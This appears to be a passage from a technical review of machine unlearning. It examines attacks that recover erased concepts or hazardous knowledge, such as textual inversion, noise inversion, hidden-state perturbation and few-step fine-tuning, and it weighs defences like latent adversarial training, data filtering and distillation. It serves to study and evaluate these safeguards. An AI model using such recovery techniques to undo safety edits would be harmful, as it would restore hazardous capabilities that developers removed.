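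For art styles, they learned each vector from six pictures and asked 50 people to rate, on a five-point scale, how well the results matched the artist's real work. The average rating rose from 1.31 when the prompt used the artist's name to 3.7 when it used the new word, which was higher than the original model scored with the name. The vector may have picked up details of the six pictures, or it may specify the style better than the artist's name does.

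### What the sample pictures could have supplied

Recovering an erased concept with a learned word vector is much weaker evidence that the model retained it than recovering Harry Potter answers with a soft token. A soft token shared by dozens of questions could hardly hold all the answers, but a vector that restores churches has to describe only one thing. A word vector in Stable Diffusion has 768 numbers, which may be enough to describe a stone building with a tower to a model that can already draw buildings and towers. Textual inversion was in fact invented to add things to a model's vocabulary, such as a particular person's toy.

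Pham and colleagues ran two controls for this problem. In the first, they trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, leaving every zero out of one training set. Textual inversion produced worse zeros with the model trained without them. In the second, they used textual inversion to generate four film characters with the original Stable Diffusion. It worked much better for Sonic and Miles Morales than for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099. In a large collection of web images of the kind used for training, they found many images of the first two, few of Gwen Stacy and none of Spider-Man 2099.

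These are the right questions, but the evidence is example pictures without scores. The pictures show that familiarity helps, but not how many recognisable churches a model could draw if it had never seen one, so we can't say how much of the 60% average comes from memory. Training a Stable Diffusion model without churches would settle this, but it costs too much for most researchers, as does retraining a language model.

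Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, provide some indirect evidence that a learned vector can't make just any model draw just any concept. They tested ten objects and three styles. Textual inversion raised recognition of the forgotten concept to 71.2% for a model edited with UCE, but only to 0.6% for one edited by gradient ascent. The gradient ascent model still drew unrelated things recognisably 52.2% of the time, against 75.0% for UCE. If the vector supplied most of the information needed to draw the concept, it should have succeeded at least occasionally on the gradient ascent model. However, gradient ascent trains a model to draw the concept badly, which could leave it worse at drawing a church, for example, than a model that had never seen one.

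Another clue comes from moving vectors between models. Pham and colleagues learned a vector on a model from which Van Gogh's style had been erased, and it made the original model produce images in his style too. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) instead learned vectors on the original model and used them in the erased one. They tested ten everyday subjects, such as aeroplanes and cats, learned a separate vector from each sample picture, and used an object detector to check whether the erased subject appeared in the results.

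| Prompt given to the erased model | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| The concept's name | 26.5% | 18.5% |
| Vector learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% |
| The same, with slight noise added to the sample picture | 74.0% | 54.2% |
| Vector learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% |

Vectors learned on the original model do much worse than those learned on the erased model, which would be hard to explain if the vectors worked only by describing an aeroplane. More likely, the original model's vectors end up near the word "aeroplane", where the edit takes effect, and noise in the sample picture moves them away from it. A vector learned on the erased model has to avoid the edit from the start. This fits suppression triggered by the name, although this test also lacks a control model that was never trained on the concept.

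### Running generation backwards

The second attack leaves the prompt alone and looks for the right starting noise. With a sampler that adds no randomness of its own, each step has the form

z(t−1) = a · z(t) − b · ε(z(t), t, c)

where a and b are fixed numbers for that step. Starting from a real photograph of a church, an experimenter can solve these equations in reverse, step by step, to find noise that leads to the photograph. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, did this for nine erasure methods, then ran the erased models forwards from the noise they had found. The table gives their results for the original model and ESD.

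| | Concept recognised: original / ESD | Relative distance: original / ESD |
|---|---|---|
| Church | 96% / 96% | 2.06 / 2.00 |
| Parachute | 96% / 98% | 2.17 / 2.43 |
| Garbage truck | 82% / 84% | 1.98 / 1.86 |
| Tench | 78% / 78% | 0.52 / 0.42 |
| Van Gogh | 88% / 88% | 1.76 / 1.77 |

Recognition is almost the same with and without erasure, and Rusanovsky and colleagues take this as a sign that the models retain the erased concepts. But a model that had learned nothing could also pass this test. For example, a denoiser that always estimated the noise as zero would shrink the picture's numbers by a fixed factor at each step when run backwards. Running it forwards would enlarge them again, so it would perfectly reproduce a picture of a church or anything else.

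They therefore also required the noise to be *likely*, meaning that the model might plausibly have started from it by chance. For k random numbers, they measured this with the negative log-likelihood:

NLL(z) = (k/2) · log(2π) + ½ · Σ zᵢ²

With 16,384 numbers, genuine noise scores about 23,250, give or take 90. The zero denoiser would fail this test because its shrunken picture would score far too low. But the formula depends only on the sum of the squares, so it checks only the vector's length. Typical noise has a length of 128, so a faint image of a church scaled to that length would pass, even though random sampling would practically never produce it.

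The *relative distance* in the table measures how far the scores for the forgotten concept lie from those for genuine noise, compared with how far the scores for ordinary photographs lie from them. A high value should mean the concept is unusual for the model. In the original model, which has forgotten nothing, the relative distance ranges from 0.52 for tench to 2.17 for parachutes. It seems to depend far more on the kind of picture than on whether the model has forgotten the subject.

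Rusanovsky and colleagues partly answer the objection that inversion can reproduce anything. They cut a church picture into small squares, shuffled them and inverted the result. The reconstruction was much less accurate than the intact picture's, at 15 decibels compared with about 26 (higher is better). The shuffled picture's noise scored 23,890, about seven standard deviations from typical, while the intact picture's scored 23,050, about two away. So the method doesn't work equally well on everything. But a shuffled picture is full of abrupt edges that no photograph has. Photographs of an object invented after the model's release would make a better comparison.

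The noise also carries far more information about the target than a word vector does. It has as many numbers as the picture, and each noise sample is fitted to a single photograph, much like a soft token optimised for a single answer. The word vector for "church" produced 500 new churches, whereas the noise reproduces the church in the original photograph. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that such noise "inherently preserves concept-related information".

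Their own inversion results reveal more about how the edit works. With an empty prompt, the forgotten object appeared in 92.9% of pictures from ESD and 94.9% from UCE. Putting its name in the prompt lowered the rate, although it stayed above 50%. Naming an object should make it more likely to appear in a normal model, so the name presumably triggers the edit here.

Later versions of the attack differ in what information they use besides the erased model. *TINA* (2026) finds the noise from a photograph using only the erased model and an empty prompt, so the recovered concept can't have come from the original model but could still have come from the photograph. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes an attack that also adjusts the noise using the original model's predictions, so its success is even weaker evidence of what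 the erased model kept.

### Attacks that need no picture

Lu and colleagues tried a simpler method, adding extra random noise after every step of an otherwise normal generation. The noise contains no information about churches. They ran this several times for each prompt, with seven noise levels, and kept the picture that a separate model rated closest to the concept.

| | Name only | Ordinary random sampler | Extra noise |
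|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, cross-attention layers edited | 3.6% | 20.4% | 30.7% |
| ESD, other layers edited | 1.0% | 13.0% | 27.7% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 16.9% | 21.9% |

This method resembles sampling a language model at a higher temperature, and the same caution about repeated tries applies. A standard sampler that adds some noise at each step already recovers much of the erased material. If it had fewer tries than the new method, repetition may account for part of the remaining gain. Still, luck is unlikely to explain a recognisable French horn, and the attacker supplied only the name. I expect a model never trained on these objects would do worse on most of them, though perhaps not on garbage trucks, whose name describes them. The recovery rates are lower than with textual inversion, but they are better evidence that the model retained the concepts.

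The paper also sketches a proof that extra noise can bring back an erased concept. The proof assumes that some intermediate states still carry a trace of the concept, so it isn't evidence that they do.

In a different test, the original model began each picture and the erased model finished it. UCE's model produced the erased concept in 42.7% of cases when the original did the first 5 of 50 steps, and in 62.1% when the original did the first 10. This test is similar to stitching, with an unfinished picture in place of hidden states, and has the same weakness. Lu and colleagues also blanked out part of a picture and had each model fill it in. Even the gradient-ascent model scored 61.7%, but the classifier saw the whole picture, including the part that was not blanked out.

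In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed the hidden states inside the denoiser. They wrote pairs of prompts that described the same scene with one substitution, such as a dog for a cat, and recorded how the original model's states differed within each pair. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a hidden state into a small number of active features, to find a few dozen features that responded less to the concept after erasure. They combined the original model's values for these features into fixed directions and added them to the erased model's states at every denoising step, in scenes they had not used to build the directions.

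| | ESD (cross-attention): chosen / random features | UCE: chosen / random features |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Cat | 74% / 0% | 76% / 0% |
| Fire hydrant | 69% / 0% | 92% / 4% |
| Seurat | 94% / 0% | 78% / 0% |
| Van Gogh | 12% / 0% | 15% / 0% |
| Monet | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

These rates are somewhat inflated, because each is the better test result from two ways of choosing layers. Some pictures counted as successes showed only the texture or parts of the object.

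The random features show that disturbing the model isn't enough to bring a bicycle back, but they don't show where the bicycle came from. In the WMDP experiments, one direction restored hundreds of answers that it could hardly have contained. Here, the direction only has to convey "bicycle", and it came from a model that had learned what bicycles look like. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the erased model may be building the object from the information they supplied. The failures are hard to interpret too. Pham and colleagues recovered artists' styles from ESD and UCE with learned words, so a low score for Van Gogh may reflect a weak direction rather than a thorough edit.

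### Memory Self-Regeneration

Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, combined noise inversion with retraining. They ran a few pictures of the erased concept backwards through the model, then blended pairs of the resulting noise vectors to generate more pictures. The blending follows a curve, so the midpoint between two perpendicular vectors of length 128 also has length 128. Blending along a straight line would give a midpoint of length about 91, which is too short for typical noise and tends to produce blurred pictures.

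The steps so far don't change the weights. The next step changes the denoiser's weights by training a small low-rank adapter on the pictures, so the recovery scores don't come from a latent-space attack. The table shows the share of lost accuracy that returned.

| | Parachute | Church | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 81% | 72% | 49% |
| SalUn | 85% | 62% | 51% |
| AdvUnlearn | 4% | 18% | 8% |
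| Scissorhands | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Polowczyk and colleagues call quick recovery a sign of short-term forgetting, where the model has only lost access to the concept, and slow recovery a sign of long-term forgetting, where something else has replaced it. But the sample pictures could have taught the model what a parachute looks like, so a high score doesn't prove that the model still had that knowledge. Differences between methods are more informative because every model got the same kind of help.

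Those differences also show that noise inversion distinguishes poorly between models. In Rusanovsky and colleagues' test, models edited by ESD, AdvUnlearn and Scissorhands all reproduced churches 96% of the time, with almost identical accuracy. Noise inversion gives the same result for models that recover 72%, 18% and 2% of their churches, so it probably doesn't measure what the models retain.

A low recovery score doesn't prove that a concept was deleted. Polowczyk and colleagues note that AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder, so the denoiser should still be able to draw a church as well as before. But they describe the original knowledge as replaced. It seems more likely that the score is low because training an adapter in the denoiser is a slow way to get around a block in the text encoder.

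### Models that read pictures

Researchers also apply unlearning to vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal in the usual way, as closeness to a retrained model, but one training objective it describes requires much less. It penalises the model only when the similarity score between a forgotten picture and its name is above a threshold m. If m is 0.2, a pair that scored 0.8 before unlearning satisfies the objective at 0.19, even if the picture's hidden states haven't changed. Another part of the model could then still recognise the picture, which an experimenter could test with a probe, using a retrained model as the control.

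## Training models to withstand changed hidden states

A developer can build the attack into unlearning, a method called *latent adversarial training*. While the developer edits the weights, a second optimiser changes the hidden states to bring the forgotten text back, and training continues until those changes stop working. This usually lowers scores on the forget set and makes prompt attacks less effective, but a model that withstands the changes can still have the knowledge. Filtering the material out before training, or copying an unlearned model's behaviour into fresh weights, takes more compute but makes the knowledge harder to recover by fine-tuning.

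### A game in two steps

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into the layers before the change, f, and the layers after it, g. The inner step keeps the weights θ fixed and looks for the change δ that makes the forgotten text y most probable. The outer step keeps δ and updates the weights to make y improbable again. For unlearning, the two steps amount to

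max over θ of E_F [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

E_F is the average over the forget set, and the cross-entropy loss L is low when the model gives y a high probability. The limit ε stops the attacker from overwriting the hidden state altogether. A separate loss on other text protects the rest of the model's knowledge.

In earlier versions of this training, the attack only pushed a model away from the output its developer wanted. The attack used by Sheshadri and colleagues pushes the model toward particular text, which suits unlearning because the developer knows what should not come back. They usually changed the hidden states at four evenly spaced layers, limited the length of δ separately at each layer, and chose the limits by trying several values. When they combined the method with RMU, they got the best results by changing the states just before the layer that RMU targets.

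### Why withstanding the attack is not deletion

In the earlier two-question example, the suppressed model's scores for A, B and "don't know" on question 1 were (2, 0, 5). To get the answer A, an attacker has to close the gap of 3 between the scores for A and "don't know". The smallest change that does this raises the score for A by slightly more than 1.5 and lowers the score for "don't know" by the same amount, which is a change of length about 2.1. If ε is 3, the attack works and the developer has to edit the weights again.

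| State for question 1 | Shortest change that gives A | Withstands changes of length 3 | One fixed vector recovers both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed: (2, 0, 5) | 2.1 | No | Yes |
| Suppressed more strongly: (2, 0, 7) | 3.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Deleted: (1, 1, 5) | 2.8 | No | No |

Raising "don't know" from 5 to 7 is enough to defeat the attacker. But the training has only strengthened the block, so anyone who exceeds the limit and subtracts (0, 0, 7) from the states for both questions still gets both answers.

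The deleted model fails the same test. A change of length 2.8 makes it output A, although it has no information about which answer is right. The attacker knows the answer and fits a separate change to each text, much as Chen and colleagues did with soft tokens, so it can give the model the answer through the change. Training against such an attacker rewards a model for ignoring the answer even when someone gives it. A model that had never learned the fact would have no reason to do this.

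In a real network, training might also weaken the stored information, because that makes the attack harder too. The formula doesn't determine which of these happens.

### Harry Potter and two examples of biology

To make Llama-2 7B forget the Harry Potter books, Sheshadri and colleagues started with Eldan and Russinovich's method, which trains the model on rewritten versions of the books. They added a loss that lowers the probability of the original text, then added latent adversarial training. They used Eldan and Russinovich's familiarity score to measure how familiar the model remained with the books.

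| | MMLU | Ordinary prompts | Spanish prompts | Summary of the books in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.7% | 0.533 | 0.683 | 0.575 |
| Eldan and Russinovich's method | 46.3% | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.071 |
| With the extra loss | 45.6% | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.116 |
| With latent adversarial training as well | 43.9% | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.039 |

Familiarity fell in every test, and the MMLU score was 1.7 points lower than in the row above. The last column is hard to interpret without a control. A model that had never seen the books could presumably pick up some names from a summary, so 0.039 may be lower than it should be.

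For WMDP, they used Zephyr-7B, which scored 62.5% on the biology questions and 59.9% on MMLU before unlearning. They then trained repeatedly on two examples from the forget set for up to 20 steps and recorded the highest accuracy reached.

| | MMLU | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 48.0% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 |
| Gradient ascent with latent adversarial training | 56.6% | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 |
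| RMU | 59.2% | 31.9% | 50.3% | 18.4 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 58.0% | 25.0% | 43.0% | 18.0 |

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that their method makes relearning harder, because relearning closed 59.9% of the gap to the original model on average, against 74.7% without the method. But the gains in percentage points were almost the same. Averaged over biology and cybersecurity, the two examples raised accuracy by 15.9 points with latent adversarial training and 15.7 without it. The models trained with it ended lower mainly because they started lower. The similar gains don't prove that the forgetting was equally shallow, since even thorough unlearning can't push accuracy much below 25%. But the evidence that the method made forgetting deeper is weak, and with only three runs per method, the seven-point difference between the two RMU models after relearning is within the noise.

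All of these unlearning tests used prompts or fine-tuning. None checked whether the models could withstand a larger change to their hidden states or a change at a different layer.

### Latent Adversarial Unlearning

Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, added the same game to gradient ascent and NPO. They called the method Latent Adversarial Unlearning and presented it at AAAI 2025. For each batch of text, they took six steps to optimise a change of bounded length to the hidden states at layer 4, then updated the weights with that change in place.

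The test used RWKU, the benchmark of real people. Ten people were unlearned, each by a separate model. The scores are the word overlap with the correct answers, in percent, averaged over the ten people. "Neighbouring facts" are closely related to the person, but the model should keep them. For example, a model that has unlearned J.K. Rowling should still be able to name Harry Potter's best friends.

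| | Llama-3 8B: forgotten person | Llama-3 8B: neighbouring facts | Llama-3.1 8B: forgotten person | Llama-3.1 8B: neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 87.6 | 66.2 | 72.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 52.4 | 41.4 |
| The same, with the latent attacker | 57.2 | 74.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 | 38.3 | 66.7 |
| The same, with the latent attacker | 15.5 | 63.3 | 18.7 | 58.6 |

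The latent attacker made models forget much more with both methods, especially NPO. It also had larger side effects than the abstract suggests. The loss of neighbouring knowledge was 15.7% for NPO on Llama-3 and 41% for gradient ascent on Llama-3.1, though Yuan and colleagues put it at under 11.6%. Their claim of almost no effect on general ability holds for NPO, but with gradient ascent on Llama-3.1 the score for general factual knowledge dropped from 48.7 to 28.8.

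Changes at early layers worked best, changes at late layers gave about the same result as ordinary unlearning, and changes to the embeddings had no effect. Even a small, unoptimised random vector improved forgetting, so some of the benefit may come from training with noise rather than from training against an attacker.

To test robustness, Yuan and colleagues optimised short strings of ordinary tokens that brought back the forgotten answers when added to a question. The strings raised the overlap score nearly twice as much on models unlearned by ordinary NPO as on models trained with the latent attacker. The comparison between the two kinds of model is fair, but the optimiser had the right answers as its target, so the results are weak evidence of what either kind had stored. According to the abstract, the strings recovered knowledge in 55.2% of questions, but that figure appears to be an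 average overlap score, which was already about 40% with no attack.

A later method, *AGT^AO* (2026), delays the latent attacker until after a warm-up period, because starting it too early makes unlearning unstable.

### Eleven attacks on eight methods

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of attacks in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make Llama-3 8B unlearn hazardous biology and saved eight versions of each model during training. Adding one public model gave them 65 models. They attacked each model with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of *tampering*: changing the embeddings, changing the hidden states, deleting 15% of the weights, and three kinds of fine-tuning.

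Che and colleagues made the embedding and hidden-state attacks universal by optimising one change on 64 held-out questions and applying it to the sentence that introduces every test question. The hidden-state attack made its change at layer 5.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the best version of each model, judged by how much it forgot and how much general ability it kept. The last column is a quality rating of that version's written answers.

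| | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Writing (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
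| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

Circuit breaking trains a model to make its hidden states on forget-set text orthogonal to the original ones. It performed best before tampering, but tampering restored most of the knowledge the model had lost. Only TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning, kept this knowledge well below the level in the other models after tampering, but the TAR model could hardly write a coherent answer.

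Latent adversarial training did not help RMU here. The model trained with it had more of the unlearned knowledge than the model trained without it, both before and after the attacks. This contradicts the results on Zephyr-7B, although differences in settings and in which checkpoint was best could explain some of the discrepancy.

#### How the attacks ranked

Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of attack. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also needed little compute, taking at most 50 training steps, while each embedding or hidden-state attack took 600 forward and 600 backward passes. The most compute-intensive prompt attack took up to 25,600 forward passes.

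The embedding and hidden-state attacks were more useful for prediction. They tended to work on the same models as the best prompt attack, even though nobody had used those prompts to develop them. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also predicted the success of prompt attacks. An auditor who finds a model vulnerable to a changed hidden state therefore has some reason to expect that a prompt could succeed too. Che and colleagues also tried to predict the success of the best prompt attack from four other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual success rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks.

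However, the eight versions of each model come from the same training run, so the 65 results are far from independent, and Che and colleagues do not treat their p-values as formal tests. The relationship was also weaker for a private attack by the UK AI Security Institute that most of the researchers could not see. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text still predicted that attack's success, but the embedding and hidden-state attacks predicted it less clearly.

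#### One training step

Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning can undo current unlearning methods, though the settings they list also include runs of 25 and 50 steps. A single step of fine-tuning on 64 biology texts from the retain set raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

Like Łucki and colleagues' result with ten retain-set examples, this is good evidence that most of the recovered ability was already in the weights.

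### Aiming at the smaller components

If one step of training can reverse an edit, the edit may have changed the wrong part of the hidden states. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied principal component analysis to Llama-3.1 8B's activations on the forget set. A few *dominant* directions account for most of the variation, and many *minor* ones account for the rest. Unlearning mostly changed the activations along dominant directions, and fine-tuning then reversed those changes, often by more than 90%. Changes along minor directions were more likely to survive.

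Their simplified theory gives the share of a change that T steps of fine-tuning reverse:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

Here σ² is the variance along the direction and c is a positive constant. Suppose c · σ² · T is 3 for a dominant direction, so fine-tuning reverses 95% of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses 3%. Ten times as many steps would raise this to 26%.

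Minor Component Unlearning therefore removes the dominant part of each state before computing the unlearning loss:

P(h) = h − Σ (h · vₖ) vₖ

The vectors vₖ are the average direction of the states and their top principal components. Xiao and colleagues applied this to RMU and to MLP breaking, a method that pushes each MLP output away from its original direction. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the training gradients instead.

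To test the result, they made the model unlearn a set of WMDP cybersecurity material, fine-tuned it on 80% of that material, and measured its accuracy on the other 20%. They chose the two parts to share as little information as possible, so fine-tuning should not directly teach the tested answers. The original model scored 57.6% on these questions and 65.1% on MMLU.

| | MMLU | After unlearning | After fine-tuning |
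|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU, minor components | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU with CIR, minor components | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP breaking, minor components | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP breaking with CIR, minor components | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

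The best combination gained only 5.7 points from fine-tuning and kept nearly all of the model's general ability. Targeting minor components alone made little difference, lowering the final score by 0.7 points for RMU and 3.8 for MLP breaking. It helped more when added to CIR.

Xiao and colleagues measured robustness only by fine-tuning, and a latent-space attack might give a different result. The loss excludes the dominant components, so any information in them about the forgotten subject can remain. The RMU version also pushes the rest of every forget-set state toward the same random vector. That should leave a shared shift that an attacker could find and remove as a single direction, however well the shift survives fine-tuning. MLP breaking has no shared target, so removing one direction would probably recover less knowledge.

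### Making a known person look unknown

Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, chose a more natural target than a random vector. They wanted the model to process the name of a person it should forget, such as Stephen King, as it processes a name it has never seen.

They passed the model's hidden states through a sparse autoencoder. For every feature it found, they compared how often it was active for known names, taken from sources such as Wikipedia, and for unknown ones, such as TOFU's invented authors:

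score = (share of known names) − (share of unknown names)

A feature that is active for 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8. Features with high scores signal a known name, and those with strongly negative scores signal an unknown one. Training then minimises

L = Σ_known max(z + c, 0) + Σ_unknown max(−z + c, 0)

where z is a feature's value for the forgotten name before the autoencoder sets low values to zero, and c controls the strength of the edit. If c is 1, a "known" feature with a value of 2 adds 3 to the loss and stops contributing once its value falls to −1. The loss can't go below zero, so training has a point at which to stop, unlike gradient ascent.

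On Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B, this moved the features for forgotten names toward those of unknown names, and the models recalled less about the people concerned. Gradient ascent and NPO did not reliably produce the same shift.

The loss changes only the features that signal whether a name is familiar, although Yamashita and colleagues describe the result as "genuine forgetting". Nothing in the loss rewards erasing facts about King or making his name indistinguishable from other unfamiliar names. If the later layers still store the facts, the edit may only prevent the model from retrieving them.

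The main evaluation uses questions and adversarial prompts, which can't settle whether the model still stores the titles of King's books, but a latent-space attack could. The sparse autoencoders for both models are public, so an experimenter could increase the "known" features' activations while the model reads King's name. A vector built from the difference between known and unknown names in general, with King left out, would contain nothing about his books. If adding it brought back their titles, the model must have stored them.

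### Attacking models that never learned

Leaving the material out of training removes the doubt about whether the model has kept it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to exclude hazardous biology. Their strong filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, even in the version that also used a classifier. Because training a new model takes far more computing power than filtering, this is a poor way to handle a deletion request that arrives after training.

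The filtered models were much harder to restore by fine-tuning than the unlearned ones. They remained substantially resistant after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text had no effect on them, but it quickly undid circuit breaking on a model trained on ordinary data.

O'Brien and colleagues also ran latent-space attacks on the filtered models. These models were never trained on the material that was filtered out, so they provide a control that most WMDP experiments lack. The researchers used 32 held-out questions to optimise universal changes to the hidden states at layers 0, 8, 16, 24 and 30. The attacks were "surprisingly effective" at raising multiple-choice accuracy, but they did not work when the model had to rate each answer separately, without seeing the other options.

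A latent-space attack can therefore raise multiple-choice scores in a model that was never trained on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack teaches the model general shortcuts for answering such questions. They found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They had removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, so either some shortcuts remained or the attack helped the model make better use of its knowledge of ordinary biology.

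This weakens some of the evidence for stored knowledge. Che and colleagues optimised their embedding and hidden-state attacks on multiple-choice questions too, so part of the recovery may come from the same tricks. Direction removal doesn't train on answers, but it could restore a shortcut that unlearning had blocked along with the knowledge. Sharma and Trivedi raised an RMU model's accuracy to 48.9% by removing a single direction computed from the unlearned model, but choosing the longest option already scores 46%. Łucki and colleagues' recovery to 64.7% is much harder to explain this way, since it is far above 46% and matches the original model.

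Circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training withstood the multiple-choice latent attack better than filtering did, but filtering did better when the model rated each answer separately. Combining all three gave the strongest resistance to latent-space attacks. When the prompt contained a passage with the answer, filtered models could use it, as one would expect of a model that lacks the knowledge. Models with circuit breaking often could not, whether or not they had latent adversarial training. By the standard of a model that never saw the forget set, they forget too much, though a developer worried about misuse might prefer that.

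*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) aims for similar robustness without retraining for each removal. Its method removes material by switching off what the paper calls a "sink". After the removal of Harry Potter, such a model matched one retrained without the books in how long an optimised prompt had to be to make it reproduce passages, and in how quickly it relearned them through fine-tuning. The retrained model is the right control, but neither test is a latent-space attack.

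### Copying the behaviour into fresh weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show why matching the outputs of a model that never learned the unwanted knowledge isn't enough for unlearning. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a second one, the "oracle", on English only. They then trained both the first model and a randomly initialized network to give the same probabilities as the oracle on text in both languages.

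Both copies came to match the oracle's output almost perfectly, so an auditor who compared only their outputs would have found almost no difference between them. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all three models on Korean, the copy that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the fresh copy and the oracle, which learned at about the same rate. A second experiment showed the same pattern with multiplication and division as the forgotten skills and addition and subtraction as the retained ones.

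Developers don't normally have an oracle, so Lee, Foote and colleagues next used an unlearned model as the teacher. They suppressed the unwanted skill with gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes the output on forget-set text close to random, then trained a fresh network to imitate that model. This *distillation* made relearning much slower in every case, and sometimes almost as slow as in a model trained on filtered data.

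The reason is that a fresh network receives only the teacher's output, so information that stays inside the teacher cannot reach it. But the protection depends on how completely the teacher's output hides the information, because the student learns from all of the probabilities, not just the most likely word. In the two-question example, softmax turns the suppressed state (2, 0, 5) into a probability of 4.7% for A and 0.6% for B. The model outputs "don't know", but a student that copied those probabilities exactly would learn that A is the better answer. This may be why the weakest result came from a teacher that still answered 6.8% of the forgotten arithmetic problems correctly, compared with 1.3% for the best teacher.

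Training a new network for every request would be expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, mixes the unlearned weights with random numbers N:

new weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · N

The damaged network then learns to reproduce the unlearned model's output. Raising α destroys more of the old weights, which makes relearning harder but also makes the repair take longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as training on filtered data and used 60–80% as much computing power.

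The results on a real model are less impressive. In the WMDP experiment, Lee, Foote and colleagues shrank all of Gemma-2 2B's weights by a quarter, added no random numbers, and repaired the model with only 0.015% as much text as its original training used. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between forgetting and general ability. The researchers expect a developer with more data and computing power to do better.

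Lee, Foote and colleagues define robustness as resistance to fine-tuning and do not report latent-space attacks on these models. The two copies of the English-only oracle would be good models on which to test such attacks, because they produce almost the same output but one still learns Korean quickly. If changing a hidden state restored Korean in that copy but not in the fresh one, it would show that the attack detects stored knowledge that does not appear in the output.
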